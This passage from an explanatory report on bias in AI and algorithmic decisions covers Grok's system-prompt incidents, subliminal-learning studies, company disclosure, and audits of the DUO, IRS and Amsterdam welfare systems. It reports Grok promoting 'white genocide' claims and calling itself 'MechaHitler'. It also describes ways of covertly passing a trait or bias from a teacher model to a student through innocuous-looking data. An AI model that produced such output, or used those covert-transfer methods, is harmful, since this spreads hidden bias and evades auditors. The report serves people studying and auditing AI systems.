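| May | Give a particular response on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Somebody made an unauthorised change that broke company policy |
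| July | Do not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and match the tone of the post | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | An update activated outdated code containing these instructions |

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not name the person responsible. Critics pointed out that Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, but those claims are not evidence that he ordered the change.

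In July, the published prompt also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many observers blamed this line for the posts, and xAI deleted it. The company later said it had tested different versions of the instructions and traced them mainly to the lines in the table. Outsiders could not repeat that test on the system as it ran at the time.

The New York Times tested the published prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions. It reported in September 2025 that by 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. Changing a few sentences in a prompt can evidently shift a chatbot's political answers.

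Google and xAI both justified their guidance by saying they were correcting a bias. Google meant a bias in how image generators depict people, and xAI meant one in the politics of existing chatbots.

### Traits passed on through a model's output

Developers often train one model on answers written by another. Reading those answers may not reveal everything the new model will learn from them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment:

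1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt saying that it loves cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on the requests and responses, without seeing the system prompt.
4. Researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In the number version, researchers keep only responses made up entirely of numbers in the requested format. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 of these number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student models named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time with one training method and 3% of the time with another.

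Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that a model's parameters link unrelated tokens, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain digits slightly more likely. A student that starts with the same parameters may pick up the preference for owls while learning to reproduce the digits. This would explain why the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model.

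The training method also matters. The 87% result came from *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, while the 3% result came from retraining all the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had argued that the effect depends on LoRA and appears only when the addition is neither too small nor too large. Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each size and found instead that the smallest additions transferred the trait best. Retraining all the weights also produced the effect, but required far more data.

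Nief and colleagues found that the effect can also depend on the prompt. They used Qwen's standard system prompt while training a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In one setting, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time with that prompt but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training. An auditor who tests a model under a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

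Other replications have had mixed results:

- *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and found that random numbers and gibberish carried the preference better than medical text.
- *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) transferred preferences for animals and faces between models that process images, but the strength varied with the model and the preference.
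- *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful transfer in only one of four models when it used the original method. The method failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

None of these experiments transferred a bias against a group of people in decisions about them. Two related methods come closer to ordinary tuning. In *phantom transfer*, the teacher answers everyday questions while favouring something, such as the United Kingdom, and researchers remove every answer that refers to that country. The preference can pass even to a different kind of model, but according to Feng and colleagues, careful readers can often find traces of it in the text. In *logit-linear selection*, researchers only select pairs from an existing set of ratings, keeping those that a biased system prompt makes a model more inclined to agree with. Training on the selected pairs can pass on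 the bias, although each pair may look unremarkable.

Visible bias in a teacher model's answers is still the more likely danger when investigating a disparity. But reading the answers is not a complete check, so an investigator should also ask which model wrote them, under what system prompt, and how the developer selected them. Even a developer that publishes all its data may be unable to answer fully if a closed model wrote part of it.

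### What companies publish

Companies publish more about their principles than about their raters. OpenAI first released its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. A published prompt is useful only if it includes every instruction in force, and xAI blamed the July incident on outdated code.

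The best account of a company's raters dates from 2022, when OpenAI published *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. The paper reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It includes instructions OpenAI gave them, and 19 of them answered a survey about their backgrounds. Mire and colleagues note that little is known about who rated the answers in most datasets used for reward models.

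### Whether tuning can be neutral

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can only approximate neutrality. The way tuning works supports this claim, because a reward model has to score one answer above another, and on a contested question a refusal or a balanced summary is also a choice that some people will dislike. Leaving a model untuned would not avoid the problem, since Christian and colleagues found different values in Llama and Gemma before they were tuned on any ratings. If developers must choose, the argument goes, the people affected should be able to see what they chose.

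Some choices are still worse than others. A picture of a Black German soldier in 1943 is misleading as history whatever one thinks of diversity, and an instruction to ignore criticism of a company's owner is hard to defend on any political view. Developers can also test whether a model applies the same standard to opposing sides, even if they disagree about which side is right.

Support for disclosure crosses political lines. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, citing altered images of historical figures like those Gemini produced. The order lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by being open about ideological judgements built into a model, for instance by disclosing its system prompt or specifications.

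The usual objections to publishing training data are weaker for principles and system prompts, which need not contain personal data or anyone else's copyrighted work. Publishing a prompt may help people who want to get around it, but users of Grok found the February instruction without the company's help. Individual ratings are harder to release because they can reveal a rater's opinions. The instructions raters followed and a summary of who the raters were carry much less of that risk.

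## Tracing a disparity to its source and correcting it

An investigator who checks a system's target, labels, rules and tuning will usually find something that could explain a disparity. To show that it does, the investigator needs a test that changes only the suspected cause.

### Four explanations for one gap

In the foreign-diploma example, the model selected 50% of group A and 40% of group B because reviewers had passed over ten qualified people. Three other causes could have produced the same selection rates. The training data might have contained so few foreign diplomas that the model could not learn which ones good applicants hold. An engineer might have written a filter that rejects any diploma missing from a list. Or group B might have had only 40 qualified applicants.

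The right correction depends on what caused the disparity. If a filter removes applications before the model scores them, improving the labels will not restore them. If the reviewers are at fault, having them label more applications from group B will only produce more wrong labels.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Retrain on balanced data | The gap narrows | Training data and code |
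| Biased labels | Relabel a sample blind | New reviewers overturn more labels in one group | Original case files and labels |
| A written rule | Remove or vary the rule | The gap changes | The rule, or a way to submit test cases |
| A real difference | Compare with an independent outcome | The outcome differs between groups as much as the decisions do | Outcomes for people the system did not select, as well as those it did |

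Several causes can act at once, so an investigator should record how much of the gap each test removes and keep testing after finding the first cause.

### Retraining on balanced data

To test whether unrepresentative data causes the gap, the developer retrains the model on equal numbers from each group and measures the gap on the same test cases as before. The easiest way to balance the data is to discard examples from the larger group, but this also shrinks the dataset. The developer should therefore compare the result with a model trained on an equally small sample that keeps the original imbalance. Each version should be trained several times because the gap varies between runs. Balancing the data often hardly changes the gap, as in most of Ceccon and colleagues' experiments.

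To decide what kind of data to add, Gulamali and colleagues use their estimate of how many examples a model needs. If learning about both groups together is no harder than learning about the better-represented one, equal samples should be enough. If combining the groups makes learning harder, the disadvantaged group is probably more varied, and the developer should collect data only from that group. In a test on chest X-rays, following this advice cut the gap in missed findings by a third for Black patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes.

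Equal numbers from each group do not help if the people in the data are unrepresentative. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the *selective labels problem*, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. A common correction weights each recorded case by one divided by its chance of being recorded. Suppose officials check half of the applicants with irregular incomes and 1% of those with steady wages. Each checked case then counts twice if the income is irregular and 100 times if it is steady, so one mistaken finding about a wage earner can distort the result.

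### Relabelling a sample blind

To test the labels, new reviewers judge a random sample of old cases without seeing the original label, the model's score or any sign of group membership. The investigator then compares how often the reviewers overturn labels in each group. In the diploma example, fair reviewers would reverse ten of group B's 60 rejections and none of group A's 50. That difference of 17 percentage points is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In practice, reviewers disagree for reasons other than bias, so the difference between groups matters more than the total number of reversals.

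Blind relabelling won't reveal a fault in the original instructions if the new reviewers follow them too, so part of the sample should go to reviewers with different instructions. Hiding the group from reviewers can also remove information they need. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators rated tweets in African American English as less offensive when they were told the dialect.

### Removing or varying a rule

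A written rule is usually the easiest cause of a disparity to test. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that DUO, the Dutch education agency, used from 2012 to 2023 to find students who claimed a grant for living away from home but still lived with their parents. The score ran from 0 to 180 and depended on three factors. It was higher for students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents' address.

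People wrote this rule, so neither training data nor labels can explain who got a high score. The three facts form only 160 combinations, and for each combination the national statistics office supplied the share of students with a non-European migration background. An auditor can therefore remove distance from the rule, recalculate the scores and see how the gap changes without knowing any individual student's background.

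Holstege and colleagues also tested a method for auditors who have no data on groups. The method repeatedly divides people into clusters, looking for ones that the algorithm treats differently, and then checks the differences on records it has not used. It sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters.

| Cluster | Share of students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
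|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% | 41% |

If each cluster's rate applied equally to everyone in it, the rule would have classed about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. The method found the affected students without data on their origins, but it took the official statistics to show who they were.

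This shows that the rule produced the gap in scores, but not whether students with high scores broke the rules more often. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the study. Under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination in these checks and announced €61 million in compensation.

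### Comparing with an independent outcome

To find out whether groups really differ, an investigator needs an outcome that the suspect labels did not influence, recorded both for people the system selected and for those it didn't. Random checks are the best source of this data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, audits randomly chosen tax returns for research, checking each one almost line by line.

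*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 random IRS audits to explain a disparity in ordinary ones. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the disparity. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers. Within that group, Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

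The researchers first asked whether Black claimants underreported more tax. Among people who had underreported similar amounts, Black claimants had higher audit rates at every level. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* describes a further test, in which the researchers assumed the IRS already knew how much tax each person had underreported. If it pursued the largest amounts, it would audit non-Black taxpayers more often.

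The main cause was what the IRS chose to target. Its principal program for auditing EITC claimants looks for credits claimed in error, not for all unpaid tax. The largest underreporters among these claimants tend to hide business income and are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns more often appear to break the rules on claiming children, which leads to larger corrections of the credit. The groups did differ in the kind of error the IRS had chosen to pursue, but only in that kind, and the difference was too small to account for the whole disparity. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the prediction model added to it, perhaps because its information about who cares for a child is less reliable for some groups.

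### Which tests an outsider can run

Retraining and relabelling both require the developer's material, but outside researchers can test a rule if it is public or if they can submit paired cases. They can also sometimes test for a real difference without seeing any training data, if they can obtain outcomes independent of the developer, for example from a statistics office, a hospital or a random check.

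Missing records limited the audit of the Barcelona employment agency. Galdón-Clavell divided the agency's process into seven stages and found that men's lead in reaching the shortlist fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but could not explain the improvement. The platform did not disclose its ranking method, so the auditor could not test how changing it would affect the gap. The auditor also lacked the vendor's own fairness tests and the applicants' qualifications and work experience, and could not compare outcomes after shortlisting because there were no systematic records of them.

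### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a needless investigation burdens applicants even if the city later grants the benefit. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

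The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

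The city admitted that its staff could interpret the label "investigation-worthy" in different ways. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

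The table gives the results for the first model. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Labelled investigation-worthy | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| True positive rate | 59.2% | 44.4% |

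Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

### What the error rates leave open

Each group's base rate is the share of its applicants labelled "investigation-worthy". Among non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 53.04% and was wrong about a third of them, so it wrongly flagged 17.68% of the group. These people made up 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants labelled as not needing investigation, which is the false positive rate. That label therefore covered 17.68/43.88 = 40.3% of the group, and the other 59.7% were labelled "investigation-worthy". For Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 13.70/25.86 = 53.0% labelled as not needing investigation and 47.0% labelled "investigation-worthy".

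We can't conclude from the table that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes. Suppose the true rate was 47.0% in both groups, and staff wrongly labelled 127 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants as investigation-worthy. The model would still have flagged the same people, and every figure in the table would be the same, but the true error rates would differ. The next table assumes that the model flagged these 127 people as often as others with the same label, and that the labels of Dutch applicants were correct.

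| | Non-Dutch, if labels are correct | Non-Dutch, if 127 in 1,000 are wrong | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly investigation-worthy | 60% | 47% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 48% | 26% |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 48% | 40% |

In the case with wrong labels, a flag on a non-Dutch applicant is less reliable than one on a Dutch applicant, which is the opposite of what the city's figures suggest.

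The way caseworkers chose people to investigate could also produce the gap, even if every label were correct. If they required stronger evidence to refer non-Dutch applicants for investigation than Dutch applicants, investigations of non-Dutch applicants would succeed more often. The city's test of its caseworkers makes this plausible, because they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

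Blind relabelling could distinguish between some of these explanations. If 127 in 1,000 labels were wrong, new reviewers should overturn about a fifth of the "investigation-worthy" labels given to non-Dutch applicants. To learn whether the groups really differ, the city would have to investigate applicants at random. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. If the true rates were 3% in one group and 6% in the other, the city would need roughly 750 random investigations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more than 1,400 of those 1,500 people would have done nothing wrong. Records from before 2007, when the city visited every applicant at home, might make new investigations unnecessary, but they would be old and the visitors may have had biases of their own.

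### Why equalising one measure can upset another

Earlier arithmetic showed that equal true and false positive rates give unequal false discovery rates when base rates differ. The general relation, with p as the base rate, is

false positive rate = true positive rate × p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR)

where FDR is the false discovery rate. It holds because a model with a given FDR makes FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for each correct one. If Smart Check had found half of the investigation-worthy applications in each group, and a third of its flags had been wrong in each, the false positive rate would still have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 22% for Dutch ones.

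When base rates differ, the formula rules out equality on all these measures at once, except in special cases such as a model that makes no mistakes. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the result in calling it mathematically guaranteed that reducing one kind of bias will increase another. However, a developer that only shifts errors between groups usually has to choose which kind of bias to reduce.

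Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigation. This share also depends on the base rate. With the base rates above, a model that met the city's standard would still have a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would be more likely to be flagged. All these measures also rely on the labels being correct. If the labels are wrong, the city could equalise the measured shares while the true shares remain unequal.

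### How reweighting works

By the city's measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality, using *reweighting*, which makes some training examples count more than others.

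A standard formula multiplies the group's share of the data by the label's share, then divides by the share of examples that have both. The result is a weight that gives every group the same weighted base rate. With equal numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the base rates above, the weights would be:

| | Labelled investigation-worthy | Labelled not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 0.89 | 1.16 |
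| Dutch | 1.13 | 0.88 |

Amsterdam shifted the weights in the same directions, but between non-Western and Western nationalities. The model doesn't use nationality as an input, so the weights change how the other inputs affect the score. A pattern of addresses or past benefits that is common among non-Western applicants now adds less to the score.

*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) cites earlier work by Jiang and Nachum that uses reweighting to correct for label bias. The method makes sense if staff gave one group too many "investigation-worthy" labels more or less at random. If the difference in base rates is real, reweighting trains the model to ignore it. Reweighting also cannot correct a perfectly consistent labeling error. In the diploma example, every applicant with a foreign diploma has a negative label, so the share of positive labels among them is zero under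 any weights, and the model still rejects all ten.

In testing, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, as the city wanted, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, had warned that balancing nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups such as women with a migration background.

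### The reversal in the 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. *Algorithm Register's Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public government register, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But in the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The first model had been biased against men and non-Dutch nationals.

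Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports published the error counts behind its analysis, which makes its account easier to check.

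One likely problem was the threshold. More than half of the training examples were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If the training data were evenly split and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would correspond to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. In the real population, the odds would be 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. A real probability of 56% would require a score of about 0.94. This could explain why the model flagged too many people, and raising the threshold would have been an easy correction.

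It explains the reversal less well. In testing, the reweighted model had equal shares of wrongful flags, which implies a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants. If each group's rate had stayed the same among real applicants, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would have remained about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, so something else must have changed.

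The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city had tuned the weights on people whom caseworkers already found suspicious, and the same inputs could relate differently to nationality among ordinary applicants. The mix of applicants may also have changed since 2021 and 2022, the years the test data came from.

Staff judgement may also explain the disparity. After the model flagged an application, an employee decided whether it deserved investigation. The pilot's wrongful flags fell disproportionately on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often without the model. If staff were quicker to clear these groups after a flag, both processes would seem to flag them too often. Having independent staff judge the same files without names or nationalities would test this.

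Chance could also explain part of the result. If the system wrongly flagged 10.0% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the rates would differ by 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of bias. If the rates were 20.0% and 24.4%, they would differ by 2.1 standard errors. Both pairs fit the description "22% more likely", so that figure alone is not enough to tell whether the reversal between men and women was real.

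### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Case | Measured result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Smart Check | Nearly equal wrongful flags by nationality in testing, but the opposite bias in the pilot | Wider gap for parents |
| New target | American tax audits, simulated | Smaller Black share of those audited, more underreporting found | Higher cost per audit |
| Relabelling | Tweets in African American English | Lower average offensiveness rating when annotators knew the dialect | Nobody showed which ratings were right |
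| Changing a rule | Kidney transplant waiting times | 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates | Missing records left many patients out |
| Withdrawing the system | Smart Check | An end to the model's wrongful flags | A return to caseworkers with their own biases |

These results come from different fields and use different measures, so they cannot be ranked. The kidney rule change has the best evidence of helping real people, because researchers counted transplants before and after it. Removing inputs helped less in Rotterdam, which changed its welfare model four times before suspending it.

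Changing what a model predicts looks most promising where the existing target measures the wrong thing. In the tax simulation, the number of audited EITC claimants stayed the same, but the IRS would look more at business income and less at claims for children. It would find more underreporting, though each audit would cost more. In the health-care case, predicting illness instead of cost reached more Black patients. Both results come from historical records, and a correction that works on old records can fail on new applicants, as it did with Smart Check.

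Relabelling has the weakest evidence of the five remedies. The tweet experiment changed ratings but did not test a deployed system trained on the new ratings. Relabelling is still the most direct remedy when a blind sample has shown that the labels are wrong, because reweighting changes how much each label counts without correcting it.

Withdrawal stops a faulty system at once, but its benefit depends on what replaces it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official responsible for social affairs, ended the Smart Check pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, and some of its staff had wanted another year to improve the model. Caseworkers went back to screening applications without it, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch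 nationals. The city promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times, the Pulitzer Center found in 2025.
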